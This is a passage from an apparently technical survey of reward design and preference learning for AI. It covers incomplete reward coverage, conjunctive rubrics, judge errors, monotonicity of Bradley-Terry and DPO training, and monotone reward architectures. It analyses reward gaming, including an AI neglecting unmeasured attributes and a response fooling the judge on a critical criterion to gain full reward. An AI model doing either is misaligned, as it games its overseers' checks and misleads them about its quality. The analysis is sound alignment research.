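For example, take three attributes with equal true weights of 1, a budget of 9 units of effort, and quality equal to the square root of effort. The ideal division is 3 units each, for a value of 5.20. Suppose the reward measures only the first two attributes, with the correct weights, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1, 1 and 0.5. Because quality is the square root of effort, the AI divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. It spends 4, 4 and 1 units, for a value of 5.00. At λ = 0.9, the third attribute gets 0.04 units and the value falls to 4.44.

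Wang and Huang also claim that, when the production functions are the same, a measured attribute with an index above 1 gets more effort than is ideal. This doesn't follow, because attributes compete for one budget. With the two reward weights changed to 2 and 10 and λ back at 0.5, the indices are 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5, but the first attribute gets about 7% of the effort instead of its ideal third, because nearly all of it goes to the second. The correct threshold, 3.3 here, is the AI's return on the last unit of effort divided by that return under the ideal division.

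Developers could still use the index before training by asking experts or users to estimate the true weights, and estimating the reward weights from the reward model's gradients or from how its score changes when responses are altered. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses the same name for a different quantity, which it computes from a list of attributes and a set of tests labelled by attribute. It divides each attribute's coverage by that of the best-covered attribute and subtracts the result from 1. A neglected attribute therefore gets a high number instead of a low one, and the calculation does not use the reward's weights.

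### Other rules in the same model

Wang and Huang's main proof assumes that the reward and the true value are both weighted sums, and that effort on one attribute does not improve another. They acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when attributes improve together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. For nonlinear rewards, they replace each weight rᵢ with the slope of the reward at the point where the AI ends up.

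In the three-attribute example with correct weights and λ at 0.5, suppose the designers replace the sum of the two measured qualities with twice the lower one, which is a supermodular rule. The AI still divides its effort 4, 4 and 1, so making the measured attributes complements of each other does not increase effort on the third.

Putting a ceiling on the reward works better. If the sum of the measured qualities stops adding reward once it reaches the level that 3 units on each would produce, the AI spends 3 units on each of the three attributes, which is ideal. A sum with a ceiling is submodular, but the proof doesn't apply to it because the proof assumes that every rᵢ is positive. The ceiling works for much the same reason as the contractor's fixed wage, because beyond it the reward no longer competes with whatever other motivation the AI has. If λ were 1, the AI would have no other motivation,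 and so no reason to spend the spare effort on the third attribute. The designers also have to know where to set the ceiling.

The extension to nonlinear rewards is only local, which is a serious limitation for gates. While a gate is closed, the reward has a slope of zero in every attribute behind it, so the formula gives the same result as if those attributes were unmeasured. It doesn't show whether the AI would do better by making the larger change that opens the gate.

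One of their corollaries is that better coverage and better internalisation (a lower λ) are complements. They give an intuition instead of a proof, and it conflicts with itself, because it holds both that internalisation matters most when coverage is poor and that coverage matters most when internalisation is good. In the three-attribute example, measuring two attributes instead of one gains 0.88 at λ = 0.9, 0.10 at λ = 0.5, and nothing at λ = 0, where the AI already shares the true goal. The two improvements are therefore substitutes in this example. The corollary's inequality also implies this, since it makes the cross-derivative of the *loss* positive and therefore that of the value negative. Developing the two together may still be sensible, but the corollary doesn't support it.

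### The claim about tools

Wang and Huang's lower bound on the number of quality aspects grows with the square of the number of tools. They add that each aspect takes at least some fixed amount of resources to evaluate. If evaluation resources grow more slowly than that square, the share of aspects they cover must approach zero as the number of tools grows.

A shortage of checks may not appear until there are many tools. Suppose a fifth of tool pairs interact and developers add three checks with each tool. With ten tools, they have 30 checks for at least 19 aspects, so the bound implies no shortage. With 100 tools, they have 300 checks for at least 1,090 aspects. With 1,000 tools, they have 3,000 checks for at least 100,900 aspects, so they cover at most 3%. This percentage counts every aspect equally, but the harm depends on how much the missing ones matter. Wang and Huang also infer that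 distortion rises as coverage falls, but in their main proof they compare an AI only with the ideal, not with an AI under different coverage.

One objection is that a single score for the whole task, such as whether the traveller caught the plane, covers many interactions at once. They answer that a single score gives the AI only one dimension of feedback. But the AI in their effort problem also maximises a single number, and it would choose the ideal division of effort if that number weighted every attribute correctly. Coverage depends on which attributes affect the score, and a single score can depend on all of them. Whether a judge can reliably assess a long task with one score is a separate problem.

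The paper reports no experiments but proposes giving the same base model more tools and checking whether quality falls further on aspects that nobody evaluates. *reward-lens* already includes an adjustment for tools, which its documentation describes as heuristic. With T tools, it multiplies its index by log₂(2ᵀ/(T + 1) + 1) and caps the result at 1. For ten tools the multiplier is about 6.6, so any attribute whose index starts above about 0.15 reaches the cap.

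### When optimisation leaves people worse off

An imperfect AI may still be much better than no AI. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete reward eventually makes people worse off than at the start. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility U is continuous and increases with each of them. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The AI increases a proxy for U that depends on fewer than L attributes.

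They illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. As it shifts resources, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20. The proxy is only 10 there, so optimisation continues to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). This raises the proxy to 14.1 but lowers utility to 14.1, which is less than the initial 16.

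Their main theorem gives two conditions under which such a decline eventually takes utility below any chosen level, whichever continuous, strictly increasing proxy the designers use. First, for every level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. The theorem would still apply if the designers replaced a weighted sum with a strictly increasing supermodular rule over the same attributes.

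Whether the compactness condition holds depends on the shape of the true utility. Suppose U = s₁ + s₂, the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, and the proxy is s₁. The AI can raise s₁ and lower s₂ forever while utility stays at 10, because each gain in s₁ offsets the loss in s₂. The set of states with utility of at least 10 is therefore unbounded, so the theorem does not guarantee harm.

Diminishing returns can restore the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if utility and the constraint are both additive across attributes, the constraint's slopes stay above some positive number, and the utility gained per unit of constraint used is non-increasing in each attribute and approaches zero as that attribute grows. Complementarity can also restore the condition. If U = s₁ + s₂ + min(s₁, s₂), utility of at least u requires both attributes to be at least u − 10, so neither can fall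 far without lowering utility. Complementarity in what people value can therefore make omitting an attribute more dangerous, and complementarity in the reward gives no protection under this theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover a proxy with a ceiling, because such a proxy isn't strictly increasing and the AI may reach the proxy's maximum before using all its resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose other remedies, including having the AI hold every omitted attribute constant. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, but holding those attributes constant is hard when nobody has a full list of what matters.

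Designers can also keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes with the highest utility per unit of constraint. In the recommendation example, that ratio starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is right until all four attributes reach 5. The designers must then stop optimising or change the proxy. The guarantee of improvement assumes that the AI moves slowly between revisions and lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy.

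### Ten criteria and a budget of ten

If the reward does measure everything that matters, its shape can make more difference. Suppose a rubric has ten pass-or-fail criteria with equal weights of 0.1. The critical one takes 5 units of effort, the other nine take 1 each, and the model can spend 10. Under a sum, the model meets the nine easier criteria for a reward of 0.9, because meeting the critical one would leave enough effort for only five others and earn 0.6. Skipping the critical criterion is the right choice if all ten matter equally, but not if it matters much more than the others.

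The designers could also divide the criteria into two groups and reward each group only when all its criteria are met. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

| Cheap criteria grouped with the critical one | Cost of that group | Reward for it | Reward for the remaining group | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Remaining group |
| 4 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Group with the critical criterion |
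| 6 | 11 | Unaffordable | 0.3 | Remaining group |

Completing both groups always takes 14 units of effort, so the model can complete only one. It chooses the critical criterion only when that criterion's group includes exactly five easy ones. A group with three easy criteria does more harm than the plain sum, because the model meets six easy criteria instead of nine and still fails the critical one, so grouping works only when the weights and effort requirements suit it.

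Reweighting the sum also works. If the critical criterion is worth 6 points and the others 1 each, meeting it and five others earns 11 points against 9. More generally, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, prove that if any monotone rule can make a given division of effort optimal for the agent, some weighted sum can too, provided that effort varies continuously and has diminishing or constant returns.

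In their classroom example, a unit of studying adds 2 to a student's effective effort on both the test and the homework, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to only one of them. Cheating raises either score faster, but studying raises both, so suitable weights on the two scores make studying the best choice. If cheating added 5, a student could replace each unit of studying with 0.4 units of cheating on the test and 0.4 on the homework, get the same scores and have effort left over. No monotone rule, conjunctive or otherwise, could then make studying optimal.

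This theorem weakens the case for conjunctive rules, but it has two limitations. First, a division of effort counts as successful even if the agent would do equally well with a different one. With constant returns and two equally productive tasks, an equally weighted sum leaves the agent indifferent between spending 5 units on each task and 10 on one, whereas a minimum makes the even split the only best choice. Second, the theorem covers a single situation whose costs the designer knows, but a reward usually has to work for many prompts.

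Suppose criteria A and B are worthless apart but valuable together, like a correct diagnosis and the treatment that goes with it. The model has a budget of 10 units, and meeting each of eight other criteria takes 1 unit. On one prompt A and B require 6 units each, so the model can't meet both and should meet the eight others. On another they require 4 units each, and it should meet both along with two of the others.

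No weighted sum produces both choices. Suppose each of the eight is worth 1 point. On the first prompt, B must be worth less than 4 points, or the model would meet it and drop four of the others. On the second, B must be worth more than 4, or the model would keep A, skip B and meet four more of the others. A conjunctive rule that gives 10 points for A and B together and nothing for either alone produces the right choice on both prompts, because the true value is itself conjunctive.

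### What a conjunctive rule costs

All these models assume that the AI finds its best option, but training has to find it by trial and error, from responses the AI already produces. The reward for a conjunctive group is the product of its verdicts, so while one criterion fails, meeting any of the others doesn't change the reward and gives no training signal.

Suppose a conjunctive rule gives a reward of 1 to responses that meet all six criteria in a group and 0 to the rest, and the model meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others. Raising the success rate on one criterion then raises the average reward by only 1/32 as much, because the other five all hold 1 time in 32. A whole response passes 1 time in 64. With GRPO and 16 responses per prompt, no response passes 78% of the time, and every reward and advantage is then zero. When exactly one response passes, its advantage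 is +3.87, so rare successes strongly affect the update, but the model has to produce one first. Independence is the pessimistic case, and the conjunctive rule would lose much less of the training signal if responses tended to meet all six criteria or none.

Conjunctive rules can also make behaviour sensitive to small changes. If the critical criterion in the ten-criterion example required 5.1 units instead of 5, the group containing it and five easier criteria would exceed the budget, and the model would switch to the four remaining criteria. Under the sum that gives the critical criterion 6 points, the model would drop only one easier criterion. *Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) found a related problem in a more general setting, such as that of a manager who oversees several projects. The best incentive schemes in that setting are generally "fragile", meaning that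 small changes in circumstances can make effort collapse.

Judge errors are another drawback of requiring every criterion to be met. Suppose there are ten criteria and the judge is right about each 95% of the time, independently. A perfect answer then passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An answer that fails one criterion passes only if the judge misses that failure and gets the other nine right, with probability 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. For a perfect answer to pass 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right about each criterion about 99.5% of the time.

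A comparison between those two answers comes out as follows.

| Rule | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Perfect answer scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten verdicts | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| All ten required | 58% | 41% | 1% |

The conjunctive rule rarely ranks the flawed answer first. Its main drawback is that many comparisons give no information, usually because both answers get zero. It can also rarely distinguish an answer that fails one criterion from one that fails five, since both nearly always get zero.

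Assuming that the judge's errors are independent is favourable, because a model in training can learn which mistakes the judge makes consistently. Suppose that, in the ten-criterion example with equal weights, a response can fool the judge about the critical criterion for 1 unit of effort. The response can then appear to meet all ten criteria for exactly 10 units and earn the full reward of 1. Under the sum, fooling the judge gains 0.1 over the best honest answer. If the critical criterion and five easy ones form a conjunctive group, the best honest answer earns 0.6, so fooling the judge gains 0.4.

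## Theory of whether reward learning respects the comparisons it is given

In the examples so far, designers chose the combination rule. When developers fit a reward model to people's choices, a learning algorithm derives the rule from the data. The algorithm is monotone in data if adding a comparison that favours a response never lowers that response's learned score. This is a property of the algorithm, whereas monotonicity in attributes is a property of the finished rule. Many widely used algorithms are not monotone in data, and the two properties can conflict.

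### How a preferred response can lose score

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, use a linear model with two features to show that a response's score can fall when the model learns that someone prefers it. Suppose someone prefers response a, with features (1, 0), to response b, with features (2, 0). Since b has more of the first feature, the model can move a ahead of b only by lowering the first feature's weight. This also lowers a's score, which equals that weight.

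Suppose the first feature counts safety warnings and the second counts worked examples. Response a has one warning and b has two, while c has a worked example and no warning. A user finds the second warning tedious and picks a over b. If the weights start at zero and the fit includes a penalty of half the sum of their squares, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this choice gives a first weight of −0.40. Response a scores −0.40, b scores −0.80 and c stays at 0. The comparison has moved c from a three-way tie to first place, although the user never saw c.

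Bradley–Terry depends only on differences in score, so the fall in a's score does harm only because a falls relative to c. A user who wants more answers like a would therefore do better to report nothing, an incentive that Fageot and colleagues compare to tactical voting.

Now suppose the designers assume that more warnings are better and require the first weight to be at least zero. The best fit to the single comparison is then a weight of exactly zero, which leaves all three responses tied. The constraint keeps a from falling below c, but it also prevents the model from ranking a above b. If three out of four people prefer a, an unconstrained fit without a penalty puts a's chance of winning the next comparison at 75%. The constrained fit puts it at 50%, as if the majority's agreement were noise. This is an improvement if the majority clicked carelessly, but if people really do dislike the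 second warning, the constraint discards correct information, and the designers should instead score whether a response has the right number of warnings.

A fitted model can also violate monotonicity in attributes when the comparisons come from the attributes themselves. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity are treated as voters, each favouring the response that does better on it. Ge and colleagues (2024) had already shown that the best-fitting linear reward model can still rank a response above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. Polynomial reward models can fail in the same way. The paper's remedy is to use comparisons that cover the space of responses uniformly, in which case many loss functions restore monotonicity in the limit. This result depends on each principle corresponding to a straight direction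 in that space, which the paper calls a simplifying assumption.

### Three versions of the property

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, separate several things that might rise when someone prefers y to z:

- Pairwise monotonicity requires that y's lead over z, the difference between their scores, does not fall.
- Individual-score monotonicity requires that y's own score does not fall and z's does not rise.
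- Individual-probability monotonicity requires the same of the probabilities with which a language model produces y and z.

The warnings example satisfies the pairwise version, since a's lead over b rises from 0 to 0.40, but not the individual-score version. A fourth version, which they call "fully pairwise", is perhaps the most relevant to a reward model. It requires that y's lead over every other response does not fall, so c could not overtake a. If each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score (the usual softmax formula), this version also prevents y's probability from falling.

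If labellers can say how much better one response is, a new judgement in favour of y can reduce y's lead. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves that a new judgement raises the lead only if it is stronger than the model predicts. In the version with normally distributed judgements, the model predicts a judgement equal to the current lead, so if y leads by 3 and a new labeller says it is better by 2, the lead falls. Both 2025 papers therefore define the property for adding the strongest possible judgement, or for strengthening one already in the data. When labellers can only choose which response is better, every judgement is the strongest possible.

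### What holds near a minimum

The main theorem of Bareilles and colleagues concerns the pairwise version. Suppose developers have trained a model to a minimum of its loss and then add a comparison of y over z with a small weight ε. Let g be the gradient of y's lead, the list of its derivatives with respect to the model's parameters. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and let α be the rate at which the new comparison's loss falls as the lead grows. At the new minimum nearby,

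change in y's lead ≈ ε · α · gᵀH⁻¹g.

The new comparison pushes the parameters in the direction g, and H measures how strongly the existing data and penalty resist. The parameters shift in proportion to H⁻¹g, which changes the lead in proportion to gᵀH⁻¹g. If H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, the lead increases for any nonzero g.

The theorem needs four conditions. Scores must vary smoothly with the parameters. The loss and any penalty must be twice continuously differentiable. Increasing the preferred response's lead must always reduce its loss, even when the lead is already large. The starting point must be a minimum where H is positive definite and the lead changes with at least one parameter. The Bradley–Terry loss and its generalisations to graded judgements with a maximum value meet the conditions on the loss function.

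The theorem does not cover two known losses. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − s), where s is the preferred response's lead. This loss has a corner at s = 1 and is flat beyond it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (1 − s)², which pulls every lead towards 1, so if a response already leads by 1.5, another comparison in its favour reduces the lead. The theorem also does not cover losses that depend on the preferred response's own score or probability as well as on the lead, including some proposed repairs to preference training.

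The corresponding change in y's own score is ε · α · g_yᵀH⁻¹g, where g_y and g_z are the gradients of the two scores and g = g_y − g_z. This change can be negative. In the warnings example, H starts as the identity matrix, g_a is (1, 0), g_b is (2, 0) and g is (−1, 0). The products with H⁻¹g are −1 for a's score, −2 for b's score and +1 for the lead.

Individual-score monotonicity is guaranteed if pushing up any response's score changes that score at least as much as it changes any other response's. A language model has so many possible responses to each prompt that Bareilles and colleagues think this condition is highly unlikely to hold for all of them. This is a judgement about plausibility, and the condition needs to hold only for pairs that people compare.

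The theorem holds for weights of any size if the loss is convex in the parameters and the penalty is strongly convex. This covers a linear reward head on frozen features with a squared penalty. For such a model, adding any number of comparisons that prefer y to z never reduces y's lead over z, though y can still fall behind a third response.

### Falling probabilities in direct preference optimisation

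Researchers have mostly observed the failure of the individual versions in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z,

where π is the trained model and π₀ the starting one. DPO treats the first term as the score and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of responses. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels.

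The loss therefore depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the loss doesn't constrain either probability on its own, or where the rest of the probability goes. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.30 for the preferred response, 0.30 for the rejected one and 0.40 for everything else. Here are two possible results of training:

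| | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Result 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Result 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

In both results the preferred response is four times as likely as the rejected one, so with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. But in the second, the preferred response has become less likely, and most of the probability is on responses that nobody compared. This comparison doesn't show whether those responses are better or worse.

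This pattern is known as likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency to push both probabilities towards zero, and cites eleven papers on it. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), recent work links it to pairs whose two responses are similar, as measured inside the model. This fits the theory, in which one small training step on a single comparison raises y's own score if |g_y|² is greater than g_y · g_z, and g_y · g_z is large when the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways. In the warnings example, |g_y|² is 1 and g_y · g_z is 2, so y's score falls. The same paper reports evidence that removing pairs with similar responses can reduce displacement more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

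Bareilles and colleagues looked for the effect in base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and recorded how each gradient step changed the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Both scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The base models tended to behave as expected more often than the instruction-tuned ones, but Bareilles and colleagues call this difference "far from robust". The experiment shows that violations occur during training, but it does not give their rate or track their effect on the finished models' answers. It also concerns individual training steps, while the main theorem concerns the minimum that training approaches.

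### Independent scores are monotone but cannot generalise

The failures so far come from parameters that several responses share. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that the algorithm is monotone in data if every response has its own score and a squared penalty pulls each score towards zero. Fageot and colleagues extended the proof to datasets with repeated comparisons of the same pair. Bareilles and colleagues then showed that this model also has the fully pairwise property.

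One proof uses a random walk between responses that people have compared, in which the penalty gives the walker some chance of stopping at each response. Adding a comparison of a over b pushes a's score up and b's down. The push on b also pulls a's score down, through the comparisons that connect them, by a fraction equal to the probability that a walker starting at b reaches a before stopping. This probability cannot exceed one, so the downward pull on a never exceeds the upward push. Fageot and colleagues also give a physical analogy, in which the new comparison is a heat pump that warms a and cools b, while the heat spreads to other responses.

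Separate scores have a drawback that appears when the warnings example includes a fourth response, d, with three warnings and no worked example. The table gives each model's scores after the single comparison of a over b.

| Model | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Linear, first weight at least zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate scores | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |

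With separate scores, a rises and b falls, as the user would expect. But the model learns nothing about d, although d has even more of what the user disliked. Any response that nobody has compared gets a score of zero. Training a language model constantly produces new responses, so such a reward model would be useless for this purpose.

### Diffusion embeddings

Fageot and colleagues find a class of linear models that generalise while staying monotone. They call a response's list of features its embedding. The penalty in these models can also discourage giving different scores to responses that the designers consider similar.

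The condition concerns the matrix G of inner products between the responses' embeddings. The embeddings form a diffusion embedding if, for every λ > 0, the inverse of G + λI has no positive off-diagonal entries and each of its rows has a positive sum. The random-walk argument then applies again, with similarities between responses acting as extra routes between them. In the warnings example, G for a and b has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). In the inverse of G + λI, the row for b is proportional to (−2, 1 + λ), which has a negative sum when λ < 1, so the condition fails.

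The main practical case is a set of non-overlapping categories. The score of a YouTube video, for example, could be a score for its channel plus an adjustment for the video itself. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the only data are one comparison, which favours a video from channel 1 over one from channel 2. With the same penalty as before, the preferred video scores 0.52, and every other video from channel 1 scores half that, 0.26, even though nobody has compared it. Fageot and colleagues prove that this model is monotone whatever comparisons people add.

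The guarantee is easy to lose. One of their counterexamples corresponds to an additive reward for two pass-or-fail attributes, A and B. People have made one graded judgement on each pair among three responses: one with A only, one with B only and one with both. If someone then strengthens the preference for A only over both by one unit, the weight of B falls by 3/8. The model also has to fit the judgement between A only and B only, which depends on the difference between the weights, so the weight of A falls by 1/8. A response with neither attribute still scores zero, so it gains on A only, the response that the person favoured. A model with only one of the two attributes would have been monotone. For a similar reason, two ways of sorting the same responses into categories can each preserve the guarantee alone but lose it when combined.

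Designers can restore the guarantee for a given pattern of comparisons by adding a separate score for each response and shrinking the shared features enough. But the model needs the shared features to generalise. The proof also requires more shrinking as the number of responses grows, so a language model could be left with very little generalisation.

### Tests on synthetic data

Fageot and colleagues drew random embeddings for 2 to 15 items, with 1 to 15 features, and checked how often they were "good", meaning the model would be monotone for every possible dataset. Embeddings were more likely to be good with many features per item, and much less likely with many items per feature. Adding a separate score for each item made good embeddings considerably more likely.

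The researchers also tested accuracy on data with known true scores. With 25 items, 500 comparisons and 100 random repetitions, a model with both shared features and separate scores had lower error than a model with either alone. With 20 items, 10 features and 1,000 repetitions, a category model needed far fewer comparisons than separate scores to reach a given error. Both tests favoured the new models because the researchers generated the data with the structure those models assume. The first test also used random embeddings, which are not always monotone. Neither test measured how the guarantee affects accuracy, since generalisation alone could explain the improvement.

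The 2026 extension in *The Benefits of Diversity* adds ratings of single items, which it treats as comparisons with an imaginary item whose score the model learns. It proves the pairwise version for any linear embedding, meaning that a higher rating never reduces an item's lead over the imaginary one. It also limits how far any single comparison or rating can move the scores, with a tighter limit when the penalty is stronger. A comparison can still lower the preferred item's score, but only within this limit.

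The paper's simulations test accuracy. In one, with 100 items in five clusters, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the algorithm used early ratings to decide which items to compare. At the largest budget, a correlation that gave most weight to the best items was about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 with both.

### Large neural reward models

The framework of Bareilles and colleagues covers neural reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, provided that the score varies smoothly with the parameters. The local theorem then gives a reason to expect that a new comparison will raise the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. However, the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. Large networks usually have many directions in which the loss hardly changes, so the Hessian H may not be positive definite. Developers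 also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a new batch of comparisons carries more than the tiny weight the theorem assumes.

None of these results measures how often learning from a comparison lowers the preferred response's score relative to other responses in a large reward model. The Llama experiment tested language models trained with DPO, whose scores come from probabilities that must add up to one. A separate reward head does not have this constraint, but it still shares parameters between responses. Even a linear head on frozen features has to score far more responses than it has features, and random embeddings rarely gave the full guarantee under those conditions. A trained network's features are not random, so they could behave better or worse.

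## Experiments with preference models built to obey a property

Developers can rarely guarantee that a large network is monotone in data. Monotonicity in attributes is easier to guarantee if the attribute scores are explicit inputs to the combination rule. Developers can then restrict the rule so that every version of it is monotone, and training finds the version that fits best. If people's preferences are also monotone in the attributes, the model should need less data, because it doesn't have to learn monotonicity from examples. If they aren't, some error will remain however much data the developers collect.

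### Weighted sums and pairwise terms

A weighted sum is monotone if no weight is negative. Developers can enforce this by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step, or by training an unrestricted number θ for each attribute and using e^θ as its weight. They can also use a softmax, which divides each e^θ by the sum of all of them so that the weights add up to one.

A pairwise model adds a term for every pair of attributes. With scores qᵢ between 0 and 1,

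R(q) = Σ aᵢqᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼqᵢqⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The cross-derivative for attributes i and j is bᵢⱼ, so the model is supermodular exactly when no bᵢⱼ is negative. The slope in qᵢ is aᵢ plus the sum of bᵢⱼqⱼ over the other attributes. If no bᵢⱼ is negative, this slope is smallest when the other scores are all zero, so the model is then monotone exactly when no aᵢ is negative. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, which makes 55 coefficients and 55 constraints.

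The explanations with a worked example and a diagram show what happens when the constraint is wrong. Their rewards were 0.2 with neither feature, 1.0 with only the example, 0.9 with only the diagram and 1.3 with both. The pairwise model fits these values exactly with a constant of 0.2 and coefficients of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.4. If the developers require the last coefficient to be at least zero, the best fit by squared error gives 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.4. Every value is off by 0.1, and more data of the same kind would not reduce the error.

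The pairwise model also can't represent a rule that gives credit only for meeting all three criteria. If meeting just one or two of them earns nothing, every coefficient must be zero, so meeting all three earns nothing either.

### Lattice models

A lattice model stores a separate reward for each point of a grid and interpolates between the points. With two levels per attribute, ten attributes give 1,024 stored rewards, which can represent any rule for pass-or-fail criteria. Supermodularity requires all 11,520 second differences to be non-negative. Monotonicity alone requires 5,120 inequalities, one for each attribute at each setting of the other nine. If the lattice is supermodular, ten of these inequalities are enough to ensure monotonicity, because each attribute adds least when all the others are absent.

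If the model interpolates linearly in each attribute, every slope, cross-derivative and second difference between grid points is a weighted average of the corresponding differences at the grid points, so the inequalities also guarantee the properties for scores between the levels. Fitting is fairly easy in principle, because the constraints are linear in the stored rewards and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in them.

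The difficulty is the size of the grid. Scoring each of ten attributes from 0 to 4 gives about 9.8 million grid points and 281 million second differences. Most points will never appear in a comparison, so the constraints and the penalty largely determine their rewards.

### Neural networks with non-negative weights

A neural network can represent many interactions without storing a reward for every combination. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is ReLU, which turns an input z into max(0, z). If every weight in the network is non-negative, raising an attribute never lowers any unit's output, so the network is monotone.

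With ReLU, the same restriction also makes the network convex and supermodular. Each attribute score, as a function of the list of scores, is monotone, convex and supermodular, and so is any sum of such functions with non-negative weights. ReLU preserves these properties. It is increasing and convex, so applying it to a convex function gives a convex function. For supermodularity, let s be the weighted sum that enters a unit. Moving from y to the join x∨y raises s by at least as much as moving from the meet x∧y to x, because s is supermodular, and starts from at least as high a value, because s is monotone. Since ReLU is increasing and convex, the rise from y to x∨y is still at least as large as the other after ReLU is applied. The unit's output is therefore supermodular, and the same argument applies to every layer.

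Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, point out the convexity and conclude that such a network can express complements but not substitutes. Their conclusion is right, but it follows from the supermodularity argument rather than from convexity alone, since max(a, b) is convex and submodular.

Because the network is convex, it can't represent the minimum of two graded scores. The minimum is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 halfway between them, and a convex function's value at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends. The network also can't represent diminishing returns such as √a. This problem disappears with pass-or-fail criteria, because ReLU(a + b − 1), like the minimum, is 1 when both criteria hold and 0 otherwise.

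Weissteiner and colleagues remove the restriction by using a bounded ReLU, min(t, max(0, z)), which stops rising at a ceiling t. The bend at zero produces complements, and the bend at the ceiling produces substitutes. In one of their examples, three items are worth 1 each alone, but the first and second are worth 1 together, and the first and third are worth 3 together. One unit adds the first two items and caps the total at 1. Another unit has a bias of −1, so it produces a bonus only when the first and third are both present.

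They prove that these networks can represent every monotone function of 0-or-1 inputs that gives zero when all inputs are zero. The general construction needs up to 2ᵐ − 1 units in each of two layers for m items, but q units per layer are enough to fit q observations. The proof doesn't cover graded scores, though bounded units can approximate the minimum of two such scores, a and b. One steep unit can switch on when a reaches 0.1, another when b does, and a third can add 0.1 to the output if both are on. Repeating this for 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1 gives roughly the minimum, rounded down to the nearest tenth.

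A bounded network is monotone but may no longer be supermodular. Developers could keep both properties without convexity by using bounded units only in the first layer, connecting each to a single attribute, and using ordinary ReLU units with non-negative weights in the later layers. A function of one attribute is supermodular whatever its curvature, so the layer-by-layer argument still holds. The approximation of the minimum also fits this design.

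### Choquet integrals

A Choquet integral starts from a value for each set of attributes, which is the score of a response that is perfect on that set and unacceptable on the rest. Suppose accuracy alone and clarity alone are each worth 0.2, and both together are worth 1. A response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity. Both attributes reach 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 1. Only accuracy goes higher, by 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2, for a total of 0.5.

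In *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, Labreuche and Grabisch (2018) justify this rule. They assume that a person can judge how much better one option is than another, both when the options differ on a single attribute and when every attribute is either perfect or unacceptable. Under some further conditions that they consider intuitive, the Choquet integral is the only rule consistent with these judgements. A given score must also mean the same degree of satisfaction on every attribute. People can't easily say whether they prefer a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 km to a top speed of 200 km/h, so Labreuche and Grabisch fix an unacceptable level and a perfect level for each. If a language model scores both safety and clarity, a 0.6 would likewise have to mean the same degree of satisfaction on both, because the rule compares the scores directly.

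Ten attributes have 1,024 sets, so researchers often allow interactions only between pairs. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, write this two-additive version as

C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ·min(uⱼ, uₗ) + cⱼₗ·max(uⱼ, uₗ)],

where the second sum runs over pairs, no weight is negative and all the weights add up to one. Ten attributes need 100 weights.

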